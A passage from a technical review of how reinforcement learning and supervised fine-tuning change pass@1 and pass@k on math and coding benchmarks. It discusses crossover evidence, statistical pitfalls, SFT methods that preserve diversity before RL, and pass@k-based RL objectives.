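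Yang reports that removing the locked problems eliminates every crossover. This must be true at the largest k, because none of the remaining problems were solved only by the starting model. Chance also accounts for some of the 33 locked problems. Of the 27 problems that the starting model solved exactly once, DeepScaleR failed 59% and ProRL failed 44%. If each problem had a true success rate of 1 in 128, about 37% would be failed by chance.

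The wrong answers are better evidence that some problems are locked. Over 99% of attempts on these problems ended normally with a final answer. A single wrong answer accounted for 51% to 58% of attempts, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that were not locked. In half the cases, that answer was already the starting model's most common mistake. In a separate ProRL test at 16,000 tokens, 13 of 22 locked problems remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each, which is hard to attribute to chance.

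Yang then gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution to each of nine such problems and let it continue. It never reached a correct answer from the first 128 tokens, and did so only 17% of the time from the first 4,096. On one olympiad problem with the answer 179/250, the RL model's reasoning included the step needed to reach it but did not build on it, and the model answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts.

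RL can raise the success rate on one problem and lower it on another that was equally hard. The 1.5B starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Such a split lowers pass@k even if the average success rate stays the same. Two problems with p = 0.05 each have a pass@64 of 0.96. If one rises to 0.10 and the other falls to 0, their average pass@64 is 0.50. Yang allowed for this spread and found that the average hard problem improved under RL. A crossover therefore need not mean that RL makes hard problems harder in general.

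### SFT and GRPO from the same pretrained model

Public models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the training method, so Yang also trained five copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four received 100 GRPO updates on 8,000 problems, with different group sizes and KL penalties. The fifth received three epochs of SFT, or 132 updates, on the 1,405 problems in the same pool that had reference solutions.

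The test used 3,000 new problems. Yang drew 256 samples per problem from each model, then another 4,096 on the 700 problems that were hard for at least one model, and counted the rest as solved by every model at larger k.

| Training | First k below the pretrained model | Lead at 4,096 attempts, in problems |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 214 | −10 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 178 | −17 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 234 | −16 |
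| GRPO, groups of 4, weaker KL penalty | 216 | −14 |
| SFT | Never | +24 |

GRPO with groups of eight raised pass@1 by 23 points, and SFT raised it by 12. The order reversed at large k. SFT's band stayed above zero at every k and ran from +0.2 to +1.4 points at 4,096 attempts. Among the four GRPO runs, only the one with groups of eight has a certified crossover. By 4,096 attempts all four GRPO bands include zero, although the four estimates agree closely.

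This is the opposite of what we would expect if SFT lowered pass@k and RL restored it. But Yang's baseline was the pretrained model, not an earlier SFT checkpoint, and pass@4096 might have been even higher after one epoch. The run does show that SFT can raise pass@k at a very large k without a huge dataset. Kim and colleagues' reasoning-only model started from the same pretrained model, trained on many more solutions and lost its lead within 256 attempts. The two experiments used different solutions and tests, so the reason their results differ is unclear.

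Yang's warning about token limits applies to this experiment, which allowed only 3,072 tokens per answer. In another comparison, a similar limit cut off 12.8% of the same pretrained model's answers. Part of SFT's 0.8-point lead may therefore come from finishing more of its answers within the limit. The same bias would favour the GRPO models, which makes their loss more credible. Yang also describes the SFT data inconsistently, as reference solutions in the method description but as the product of rejection sampling in a later analysis. If the model wrote the solutions itself, the run was closer to expert iteration.

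The pretrained model gave 18.2 different final answers per problem in 256 samples, the SFT model 8.6, and the GRPO models 4.0 to 4.4. On one probability question, the pretrained model reached the correct bound once in 256 attempts and more often gave a wrong answer based on the normal distribution. The SFT model gave the correct answer in 39 attempts. None of the four GRPO models gave it, and over 80% of their answers were the same wrong answer based on the normal distribution.

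### Rare correct answers that RL never samples

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) uses the term "pass@k inversion" for a higher pass@1 with a lower pass@k at large k. Zhou attributes this to correct answers that are too rare to appear in the groups GRPO samples, so updates on other problems may remove them before GRPO ever reinforces them.

Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO three times. On Omni-MATH, average pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while average pass@256 went from 69.1% to 68.3% (68.3%, 67.6% and 68.9% in the three runs). Based on the variation between runs, a 95% interval for the average change in pass@256 is about −2.4 to +0.8 points. This includes zero, so the runs do not establish an overall drop in pass@256. The average scores match those Liu used to support the theory of exclusive strategies, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

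The evidence for where the losses occur is inconsistent. Zhou reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, but counts only 201 lost problems in total, so the two numbers can't describe the same test set.

On problems where all eight samples from the pretrained model were wrong, Zhou also tried replacing the GRPO update with a penalty for moving away from that model. Over three runs, this raised pass@256 to 73.0% and pass@1 to 29.0%. In every run, pass@256 was 4.6 to 4.8 points higher than with plain GRPO, a much firmer result than the inversion itself. This supports the idea that updates on such problems do harm, whatever the mechanism.

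Yang's results count against a simple version of Zhou's account, in which every problem below some success rate is lost and every problem above it is gained. The two AIME problems started with the same success rate, but one was lost and the other gained. Larger groups should also miss fewer correct answers and so lose less, but Yang's runs with groups of 8 and 16 lost at least as much as the run with groups of 4. Missed answers may still be part of the cause, along with how strongly a model already favours one mistake.

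### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

A model can reach the right number through wrong reasoning, and pass@k counts the problem as solved even if this happens only once in hundreds of attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose a stricter score, CoT-pass@k, which counts a sample only if both the final answer and the written reasoning ("chain of thought") are correct. They applied it to DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL model that Yue and colleagues had found to fall behind its pretrained model at large k. Under the stricter score, the RL model beat the pretrained model at every k up to 1,024.

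Wen and colleagues also argue that RL should improve reasoning even when it rewards only answers. Suppose that correct reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 20% of the time, and that 30% of a model's attempts reason correctly. The average reward is 0.41. Correct reasoning averages 0.49 above that and faulty reasoning 0.21 below it, so GRPO tends to reinforce correct reasoning. But the argument covers only one problem at a time, so it can't rule out losses on other problems.

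The main objection is that another model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues confirmed its reliability with manual checks, but small error rates matter at large k. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of faulty solutions, a model that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning 50 times has a 92% chance of having at least one of them accepted. This would inflate the score of whichever model guesses more.

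The judge's errors could instead favor the RL model. The criterion requires reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a judge trained on long reasoning traces might reject a pretrained model's short but valid solutions. Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand and found little guessing, but they read only a few dozen. Lucky guesses probably inflate pass@k on tests with easily guessed answers, but it is still unclear how much of the usual crossover they explain.

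### Changes that pass@k does not register

Two training methods can change a model's output in opposite ways without a detectable difference in pass@k. Rath and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 GSM8K problems with GRPO and, separately, with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). Their version of RFT was SFT on the shortest of the model's own correct answers. They ran each method three times and drew 32 samples on each of 100 test problems.

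| Measure on GSM8K | GRPO | RFT |
|---|---|---|
| Change in distinct answers per problem | −1.30 | +0.56 |
| Pass@1 | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| Pass@8 | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| Pass@32 | 96.9% | 97.2% |

Much of the difference in the number of distinct answers comes from accuracy, because a model that is wrong more often has more chances to give different wrong answers. When the researchers compared equal numbers of wrong answers, the gap shrank to 2% or 3%. Among correct solutions, GRPO's wording was still about 15% less varied. The experiment could have missed a true difference of two or three points in pass@32.

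Comparing GRPO only with RFT can hide a loss relative to the starting checkpoint. On 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH500, GRPO beat RFT at one and two attempts, but the starting checkpoint had a higher estimated score than either at every k. RFT scored significantly lower than the starting checkpoint at up to four attempts, by 3 to 3.5 points. GRPO scored 0.7 points lower at one attempt and 3.7 points lower at 16, though neither difference was significant. On GSM8K, however, GRPO improved on the starting checkpoint by about five points at one attempt.

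### Sampling temperature

RL usually makes a model's output less varied at a given temperature, so testing the RL model and the pretrained model at the same temperature can put the RL model at a disadvantage at large k. Rath and colleagues report that Yue's group raised the RL model's temperature until its entropy matched the pretrained model's. The gap in pass@k narrowed but did not close.

Temperature also changes which problems GRPO appears to harm. Yang fitted a curve relating success rates before and after GRPO, and calculated how it changed when the evaluation temperature rose from 0.6 to 1.0. The fitted values imply that GRPO harms problems with starting success rates below about 3% at temperature 0.6, and below about 7% at 1.0. The curve is a rough summary because equally hard problems respond very differently, but the shift is large enough to matter. The fairest comparison uses each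 model's best temperature at each k, chosen on problems outside the test.

### Small test sets

Many of these studies rely on small tests such as AIME. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models with 20 random seeds each. Pass@1 had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across seeds, and the variation was largest on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

Pass@k can be noisier than pass@1 even when both are computed from the same samples. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) sampled 128 answers to each AIME 2024 problem from one model and split them into 16 sets of eight. Across the sets, the standard deviation was 2.0 points for pass@1 and 5.5 points for pass@8. Pass@1 averages over all eight answers, while a single correct answer can change a problem's pass@8 from 0 to 1.

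Those figures don't account for chance variation in which problems are on the test. *STEPS* (2026) resampled the problems and found that an AIME 2024 accuracy of 77.1% had a 95% interval from 62.7% to 89.4%. It therefore does not treat differences on a single year's AIME as significant. The measured gain from RL can also depend on which years are tested. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), RL raised the number of problems a pretrained model solved within 16 attempts from 22 to 25 on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, and from 14 to 23 on the 60 from 2022 and 2023.

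In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports that pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 after RL. This is a difference of one problem, since the pretrained Qwen3-14B solved 20 of the 30 test problems and the RL model solved 19. Chance alone could explain the loss if the pretrained model had rarely solved that problem. Verma acknowledges that 30 problems do not give a tight interval, but still calls the result decisive for the models in question and treats it as evidence that RL "sharpens" a model without expanding its abilities. A difference of one problem can't justify Verma's decision to cancel a longer RL run because of this result.

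Larger gaps on larger tests are harder to attribute to chance. Minerva has 272 problems, so the pretrained model's lead of about nine points in Yue's study is at least 2.1 standard errors by Miller's formula, even without pairing the models' scores by problem. This figure is not adjusted for the many models, benchmarks and values of k that Yue and colleagues examined.

### What a sound comparison reports

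Adding problems usually helps more than adding samples. Extra samples reduce the noise within each problem, but not the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Yang compared two ways of spending about a million answers on the DeepScaleR comparison at 16,000 tokens. With 4,000 problems and 128 samples per problem from each model, the test would detect the loss 88% of the time under a strict threshold, compared with 49% for 1,000 problems and 512 samples.

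The number of samples per problem still has to reach the largest k in the claim. Two problems with success rates of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 will both usually show no correct answer in 256 samples. With 4,096 attempts, the model has a 98% chance of solving the first and a 4% chance of solving the second. Yang's statistical model, fitted to 256 samples, predicted that SFT would fall behind at k = 2,875, but it did not.

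A paper that claims a gain or loss in pass@k should therefore give:

- scores for the pretrained model, the checkpoint where RL started and, if there was an SFT stage, the SFT checkpoint with the best pass@k;
- the token limit, the share of each model's answers that it cut off, and whether a higher limit changes the result;
- the temperature for each model and how the researchers chose it;
- the number of correct samples on every problem for every model, which lets others run a paired test;
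- an uncertainty band that covers the whole difference curve, up to a k that the researchers actually sampled;
- results from several training runs, because a paired test on two fixed checkpoints can't show whether retraining would give the same answer;
- a check of the reasoning behind rare correct answers, with the error rate of whoever or whatever did the checking.

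## Supervised fine-tuning that prepares a model for reinforcement learning

Developers who plan to run RL after SFT need the SFT checkpoint that RL can improve furthest, which is often not the one with the best SFT score. Finding it by trial is slow because a single RL run can take days.

### Predicting the result of RL

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, from Meta and Virginia Tech, varied the SFT stage and kept the RL stage the same. The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base on solutions with long reasoning, changing the number or choice of examples, or the number of epochs. They then trained the checkpoints with GRPO and measured pass@1 on seven mathematics benchmarks. The project used more than a million GPU hours.

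In several cases, a higher score after SFT did not lead to a higher score after RL. Mistral's SFT score kept rising through four epochs on the same data, but its score after RL stopped improving beyond two epochs of SFT. Eight epochs gave a better SFT score than two but a visibly worse model after RL. Training on the shortest solutions raised the SFT score faster than training on random ones, but led to a lower score after RL. Every SFT dataset improved Qwen3's score before RL, but most made the model worse after RL than if it had skipped SFT.

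Some repetition still helped. In most of the experiments, training for two epochs on half the examples worked better than training for one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

The researchers then tested three ways to predict the final score without running RL: pass@1, pass@64 and the loss on held-out solutions. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the actual pass@1 after RL, where 1 means the prediction ranks the checkpoints in exactly the right order.

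| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs and number of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Epochs and number of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | not usable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | not usable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss can't be used to compare models trained on different datasets, because it also depends on how closely each dataset resembles the held-out solutions. Among models trained on the same dataset, it sometimes predicts final scores better than pass@64 does. When the researchers fitted a line to half of the Mistral checkpoints and used it to predict the final scores of the rest, held-out loss explained 79% of the variation, pass@64 57% and pass@1 29%.

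These correlations come from few checkpoints (16 for Llama and 10 for Mistral in the first two rows). The Qwen3 checkpoints finished too close together to rank, so the study couldn't test the predictors on its only model that started without instruction tuning. A correlation also can't show that raising pass@64 would improve the result of RL. To test that, researchers have to change the SFT stage deliberately.

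### What over-training does to later RL

*When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) compares a moderately trained checkpoint (2 epochs) with an extremely over-trained one (32 epochs). Both are EvoLM-4B fine-tuned on mathematics, and the model's controlled pretraining data excludes the test problems. The two checkpoints then went through the same GRPO training. The scores below are for MATH-500.

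| SFT | Entropy per token | Pass@1 before RL | Gap between pass@k and pass@1 | Pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 0.184 | 15.2% | 15.3 points | 25.7% |
| 32 epochs | 0.024 | 15.8% | 11.2 points | 22.0% |

Thirty extra epochs of supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 by 0.6 points but lowered pass@k from 30.5% to 27.0%. RL then raised pass@1 by 10.5 points for the checkpoint without the extra epochs and by only 6.2 points for the over-trained one, which therefore finished behind. The same reversal occurred in the average over five mathematics benchmarks, where the over-trained checkpoint was a point ahead before RL and 2.5 points behind after it.

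Liu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of plasticity, meaning that further training can no longer change the model much. During RL, the over-trained checkpoint had larger gradients, yet its parameters moved less and its reward improved less. That could happen if successive updates partly cancelled each other out. The low entropy suggests a simpler cause, since a model that samples similar answers gives GRPO fewer groups with both correct and wrong answers to learn from. The experiment doesn't distinguish between loss of plasticity and low entropy as the cause.

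Thirty-two epochs, with no reduction in the learning rate, is also far more SFT than most developers would use. In Havrilla's experiment, models given two and four epochs of SFT differed by only a point in greedy accuracy after PPO.

### Stopping early or averaging checkpoints

Stopping SFT early is the obvious remedy, but it lowers accuracy. It is also easy to stop too early, when the model's answers are varied but mostly wrong and high entropy is of little use. An even earlier EvoLM-4B checkpoint had the highest entropy of the three (0.281), but its pass@1 (9.7%) and pass@k (23.4%) were both lower than after two epochs.

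Dang and colleagues avoid choosing between an early and a late checkpoint by averaging their parameters, a technique called WiSE-FT:

w = δ · w_early + (1 − δ) · w_late

Here w is the set of all a model's parameters, and δ is the early checkpoint's share, usually one half. The early checkpoint comes from the end of the first epoch. The result is a single model of the same size, so running it takes no extra compute.

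For Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K, the averaged model had higher pass@1 and pass@k than the late checkpoint, and both of its scores kept rising as SFT continued. Raising the late checkpoint's temperature also improved its pass@k, but never to the averaged model's level, and lowered its accuracy. Averaging also helped Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on OpenThoughts, where SFT had not lowered pass@k.

A simplified calculation suggests how averaging the parameters of an early and a late checkpoint can improve both pass@1 and pass@32. Suppose this has roughly the same effect as averaging the raw scores the two checkpoints give each answer. If a problem has one correct and one wrong answer, and the correct one has probability 0.30 under the early checkpoint and 0.01 under the late one, the averaged model gives it probability 0.06. Pass@32 on that problem is then 87%, compared with 28% for the late checkpoint.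 Pass@1 can rise when the checkpoints tend to make different mistakes. Suppose both give the correct answer probability 0.4, but one gives 0.5 to a first wrong answer and 0.1 to a second, while the other does the reverse. The averaged model then gives the correct answer probability 0.47.

The improvement also held for methods that choose one answer from many. With majority voting or a learned reward model, the averaged Gemma model did 5–7% better than the last checkpoint on MATH500, and its lead grew with the number of samples.

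Dang and colleagues also ran GRPO from three starting points: the last checkpoint, the early checkpoint with the best pass@4, and the averaged model. The last checkpoint improved slowly and the early one improved faster, but the averaged model reached a higher pass@1 than either, with less RL data. This comparison covers only pass@1, so it doesn't show how much of the pass@k gain remained after RL.

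Liu and colleagues averaged their 32-epoch checkpoint with the base model, which raised the mean score after RL on five mathematics benchmarks from 17.5% to 19.3%. They then reset the small set of neurons that contributed most to the overconfident predictions, which raised the mean to 19.7%. Before RL, the repaired model had scored 8.1% and the over-trained checkpoint 11.8%, so a developer choosing by SFT score would have picked the over-trained checkpoint.

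The two-epoch checkpoint reached 20.0% after RL without any repair. On mathematics, the method therefore recovered the performance lost to over-training but gave no gain over stopping SFT at two epochs. On three tests outside mathematics, however, the repaired model did slightly better than the two-epoch one (15.3% against 14.1%).

### Leaving out examples the model has learned

Another group of remedies changes the loss so that SFT narrows the model less to begin with. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, keep cross-entropy but leave out the examples on which the model has already improved most. The procedure is:

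1. Before training, record the starting model's loss on every example, averaged over the tokens of its solution.
2. At each training step, compute the current model's loss on the examples in the batch.
3. Drop a chosen fraction of the batch, taking the examples with the largest fall in loss since the start.
4. Take an ordinary cross-entropy step on the examples that remain.

An example can return to training later if the model gets worse at it relative to the others. TailSFT resembles direct coverage optimization (DCO), but DCO applies the same limit to every answer, while TailSFT measures each solution's progress from its starting point. For example, if training on a solution stopped once its probability had grown fivefold, a solution that started at 0.1 would stop at 0.5, and one that started at 0.001 would stop at 0.005.

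The researchers prove an advantage for such relative limits in a simplified setting. They assume that the ideal model is the starting model with all wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. For example, if the starting model gives two correct solutions probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers a total of 0.6, the ideal model gives the correct solutions 0.75 and 0.25. If the training set contains only the first solution, ordinary SFT pushes its probability to 1 and the second's to 0. With a limit of 2.5 times the starting probability, the first stops at 0.75. If the model otherwise stays as close as possible to the starting model, the second keeps a probability of 0.036, which gives it a 44% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples.

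The theorem guarantees that the best relative limit covers the ideal model's solutions at least as well as ordinary SFT or the best fixed limit. It doesn't provide a way to find that limit, and it assumes the starting model already ranks the correct solutions sensibly. In a toy path-finding task where all the valid paths started out equally likely, TailSFT beat ordinary SFT on pass@8 but did slightly worse than simpler filtering methods.

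Malladi and colleagues tested TailSFT on the 7B base model of Olmo 3 with one mathematics dataset and three programming datasets. Pass@16 rose in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and benchmark, while changes in pass@1 were mixed. The largest pass@16 gain, from 24.2% to 41.0%, was on a test of predicting a program's output. On that test, pass@1 was only 4.2% with ordinary SFT and 13.2% with TailSFT, so much of the gain may come from avoiding unusual damage to the model.

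They then ran GRPO from both kinds of checkpoint. Each cell shows the score before and after RL, in percent.

| SFT data and test | Pass@1, ordinary SFT | Pass@1, TailSFT | Pass@16, ordinary SFT | Pass@16, TailSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, hardest MATH-500 level | 24.8 → 57.7 | 25.2 → 60.3 | 66.4 → 83.8 | 69.2 → 87.1 |
| Mathematics, AIME 2022–2025 | 3.7 → 14.4 | 4.0 → 15.6 | 15.2 → 32.8 | 18.3 → 36.1 |
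| BigCode, MBPP+ | 53.0 → 69.6 | 51.4 → 73.5 | 74.7 → 75.9 | 78.8 → 78.7 |
| Magicoder, MBPP+ | 55.4 → 70.5 | 54.6 → 73.2 | 75.3 → 78.2 | 78.7 → 80.6 |
| OpenCodeInstruct, MBPP+ | 58.3 → 74.7 | 55.8 → 76.3 | 81.2 → 84.2 | 82.4 → 84.0 |

On the three programming rows, TailSFT was behind on pass@1 before RL and ahead after it. This is better evidence than the correlations in *Quagmires*, because the TailSFT researchers deliberately changed the SFT stage and kept the RL stage fixed. Some of the differences are small, though. The hardest level of MATH-500 has 134 problems, so the 3.2-point lead in pass@16 is about four problems.

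In the same table, RL raised both pass@1 and pass@16 in nine of the ten runs. In the other run, pass@1 rose but pass@16 fell by 0.2 points. These results come from a newer model than Havrilla's and agree with that earlier result, though only up to 16 attempts.

Malladi and colleagues also propose a way to predict when TailSFT will help. For each problem that the starting model solves sometimes but not almost always, they estimate how much ordinary SFT changed the chance of success within 16 attempts. They then divide the sum of the decreases by the sum of the increases. The ratio was above 1 in 11 combinations, and TailSFT improved pass@16 on these problems in 10 of them. But the test is partly circular, because an ordinary SFT run that went badly by chance would both raise the ratio and make TailSFT look better by comparison.

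### Reweighting tokens

Other methods act on individual tokens. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, try to preserve variety only at positions where the model has real alternatives. A position qualifies if the two most probable tokens together have less than a threshold probability, which in the main experiments about 30% of positions do. At those positions, the loss is

−log p + (p − ½)²

where p is the probability of the reference token. Elsewhere it is ordinary cross-entropy.

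The researchers describe the added term as pushing p towards 0.5, but the combined loss is still lowest at p = 1. SED-SFT therefore slows the growth of confidence above p = 0.5 but doesn't limit it. Cross-entropy raises the reference token's score in proportion to 1 − p, while the combined loss raises it in proportion to (1 − p)²(1 + 2p). These rates are equal at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.9 the combined loss has a rate of 0.028, compared with 0.1 for cross-entropy.

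The researchers compared four fine-tuning losses on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and ran the same RL after each. GEM combines a reverse KL divergence with a term that rewards entropy at all positions. DFT multiplies each token's cross-entropy by the probability the model currently gives that token. Scores are average percent accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| SFT loss | 7B, after SFT | 7B, after RL | 3B, after SFT | 3B, after RL |
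|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.33 | 56.00 | 22.25 | 35.65 |
| GEM | 40.89 | 55.46 | 20.58 | 32.66 |
| DFT | 54.24 | 55.36 | 25.43 | 30.95 |
| SED-SFT | 42.29 | 57.20 | 22.04 | 37.71 |

DFT had the best score before RL and the worst after it on both models, another case in which a higher SFT score was followed by a lower score after RL. GEM made the 3B model's answers more varied than cross-entropy did, but it also scored lower than cross-entropy after RL, so more variety before RL did not guarantee a better result.

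SED-SFT's advantage over cross-entropy depends heavily on the masking ratio. On the 3B model, it finished 2.06 points ahead with a ratio of 0.7, but only 0.08 points ahead with 0.5 and 0.03 points ahead with 0.8. Most of the benchmarks also used a single sample per problem. The two-point gain could therefore largely be the result of picking the best setting.

*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop that may be what is wrong with DFT. A token that already has a high probability gets a larger weight, so training makes it more probable, which increases its weight again. Tokens that start out improbable receive almost no training. PriFT breaks this loop by taking the weights from a frozen copy of the model from before SFT. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this change alone raised pass@16 by 14.76 points over DFT-style weighting. PriFT beat the strongest earlier reweighting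 method by 3.97 points in average accuracy and 8.75 in pass@16. After RL, its lead over other SFT methods in average accuracy was up to 9.57 points.

*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes EKSFT, a variant of SFT that stops imitating the reference solution wherever the model is very uncertain or has already moved far from its starting point. At those positions, it rewards entropy and penalises further movement. The researchers used only 3,000 examples for SFT and kept another 43,000 problems for RL. Before RL, Qwen3-4B's average pass@32 on four competition tests was 68.4% with EKSFT, compared with 63.3% with ordinary SFT, and its pass@1 was 41.7%, compared with 41.0%. Most of the pass@32 gain came from one test of 30 problems, where EKSFT solved 15 and ordinary SFT solved 11. RL also gave better results when it started from the EKSFT checkpoint.

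TailSFT concentrates on the examples the model has improved on least, while PriFT gives little weight to tokens that were improbable under the starting model, so the two methods seem to conflict. Both limit how far SFT moves the model from its starting point, as do EKSFT and averaging with an early checkpoint. This limit may be what matters for later RL, but testing that would require comparing the methods at equal distances from the starting model.

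### Choosing varied solutions

A developer can also change the training data instead of the loss. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) selected solutions that use different reasoning, keeping the number of examples fixed. Yuan's earlier experiment had added solutions to the training set, so its gains could have come partly from having more examples.

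A program splits each solution into steps and uses fixed rules to label each step, for example as computation, verification or backtracking. It turns the frequency, order and branching of the steps into a list of numbers, which serves as a fingerprint of the solution's route. To build a diverse set, the program groups similar fingerprints into clusters and repeatedly picks the solution farthest from those already chosen. To build a contrasting set of the same size, it takes the solutions closest to the average fingerprint. The method needs no language model, and processing a pool of about 2.1 million solutions takes around three hours on one CPU machine.

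The researchers fine-tuned the 7B Olmo 3 model on each set, then ran the same RL on both resulting models. On a large collection of generated puzzles, the model trained on the diverse set scored 16.9 points higher in pass@8 on puzzle types that SFT had not included. Across all types, it solved 1,133 questions that the other model missed, while the reverse was true for 53. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

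The benefit also appeared in another experiment, where a single teacher model wrote all the candidate solutions. After RL, Qwen3-4B-Base models fine-tuned on the diverse set scored 3.39 to 6.17 points higher in average pass@8 over ten mathematics benchmarks, with 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 examples.

The contrasting set is a weak baseline, because nobody would normally choose the most similar solutions. Compared with random selection and several other selection methods, the diverse set raised the average score after RL by a relative 1.2% to 10.8%, which is 0.6 to 5.4 points on a score of 50%. The method also selects solutions across whole subject areas, not separately for each problem, so the diverse set may cover a wider range of problems as well as more ways of solving them.

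Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by how often GRPO gets a mixed group, one with both successes and failures. With success probability p and G samples, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Two models that are both right half the time on average can differ in how often they produce mixed groups. If a model has p = 0.5 on every problem, more than 99% of its groups are mixed when G = 8. If a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, none of its groups are mixed.

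To check this, the researchers drew eight samples on each of 64 mathematics problems before RL. The model trained on diverse solutions gave both correct and incorrect answers on 35 problems (54.7%), compared with 30 (46.9%) for the model trained on similar solutions, although the first model was slightly less accurate. A difference of five problems is too small to establish the explanation, though the two models trained on puzzles differed in the same direction.

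### Model sizes and the strength of the SFT baseline

The largest model in these experiments has 12 billion parameters, and most have between 3 and 8 billion. The results may not hold for stronger models. In *Quagmires*, SFT on public reasoning data often made Qwen3 worse after RL. A method that preserves more of the starting model might help in such cases, or skipping SFT might work as well.

Only some of the studies show that both accuracy and pass@k stay higher after RL. The GRPO runs that started from averaged checkpoints, SED-SFT models and the over-trained checkpoint were compared only on single-attempt accuracy. TailSFT kept a lead in pass@16 after RL in four of five comparisons. Its lead was slightly larger than before RL on the mathematics tests but shrank on the programming test, in one case from 4.1 points to 2.7. Models trained on diverse data kept their lead at 8 and 32 attempts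 on the generated puzzles. None of these comparisons used the hundreds of attempts at which Yue's pretrained models overtook their RL versions.

A fair baseline would be ordinary SFT with the number of epochs and learning rate that give the best result after RL. The two-epoch EvoLM-4B checkpoint comes closest to this, and the repaired over-trained model did not beat it on mathematics. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that careful SFT followed by RL remains hard to beat, and that comparisons with newer methods can depend on how SFT is implemented. TailSFT's reported gains are over ordinary SFT. It was not compared with averaged checkpoints, though adding that comparison would take almost no extra work.

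## Reinforcement learning objectives that aim at both measures

Developers can also try to keep both scores high by changing what RL maximises. Ordinary RL maximises pass@1, which counts a gain of 0.01 in p, the chance that one attempt is correct, the same on a hard problem as on an easy one, even though the gain is harder to get on the hard problem. If a model chooses between a correct and a wrong answer by a single score, a small change in the score changes p in proportion to p(1 − p). That product is about 0.05 at p = 0.05 and 0.24 at p = 0.6, so the same change in score moves p about a fifth as much on the harder problem.

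### The gradient of pass@k

For one problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p

With k = 8, the factor in front of ∇p is 8 × 0.95^7, or about 5.6, at p = 0.05. At p = 0.6 it is 8 × 0.4^7, or about 0.013, because eight attempts already solve such a problem 99.9% of the time. Maximising pass@8 therefore increases the weight of the harder problem relative to the easier one by a factor of more than 400, compared with ordinary RL.

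The factor never exceeds k, but ∇p keeps shrinking as p falls, so problems the model almost never solves still give little signal. For k = 8, the signal is strongest at p = 1/9.

### Pass@k training

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, use pass@k as the reward. In the simplest version, the model might write 32 answers to a problem, which the software divides into four groups of eight. A group earns a reward of 1 if it contains a correct answer. The software computes each group's advantage by comparing the groups' rewards, as GRPO does with single answers, and gives that advantage to every answer in the group. A wrong answer therefore gets the same advantage as a correct answer in its group.

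Four groups make a noisy comparison, so the final version averages over every possible group of k. If W of the N answers are wrong, the share of groups with at least one correct answer is

R = 1 − C(W, k) / C(N, k)

which is the standard pass@k estimate. With σ = √(R(1 − R)), the advantages are

correct answer: (1 − R) / σ

wrong answer: (1 − R − C(W − 1, k − 1) / C(N − 1, k − 1)) / σ

The last fraction is the chance that a wrong answer's group contains no correct one. For 32 answers and k = 8, the formulas give:

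| Correct answers out of 32 | GRPO: correct, wrong | Pass@8 training: correct, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.87, −0.26 | 1.12, −0.07 |
| 16 | 1.00, −1.00 | 0.035, −0.035 |
| 28 | 0.38, −2.65 | 0, 0 |

When 28 of the 32 answers are correct, every group of eight contains at least one correct answer, so the model learns nothing more from the problem. As in GRPO, it also learns nothing when all 32 are wrong. Dividing by σ reduces the extra weight on hard problems. With many samples, a problem with p = 0.05 gets 23 times the weight of one with p = 0.6, compared with more than 400 times under the exact gradient.

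The table shows pass@1 and pass@k in percent. The puzzles come from Enigmata, a collection of 36 kinds of logic and number puzzles, and the mathematics scores are averages over four sets of competition problems.

| Model and test | Start | Ordinary RL | Pass@k training | Pass@k training, then ordinary RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, puzzles | 4.7, 10.1 | 12.9, 21.3 | 17.9, 29.8 | 30.8, 40.6 |
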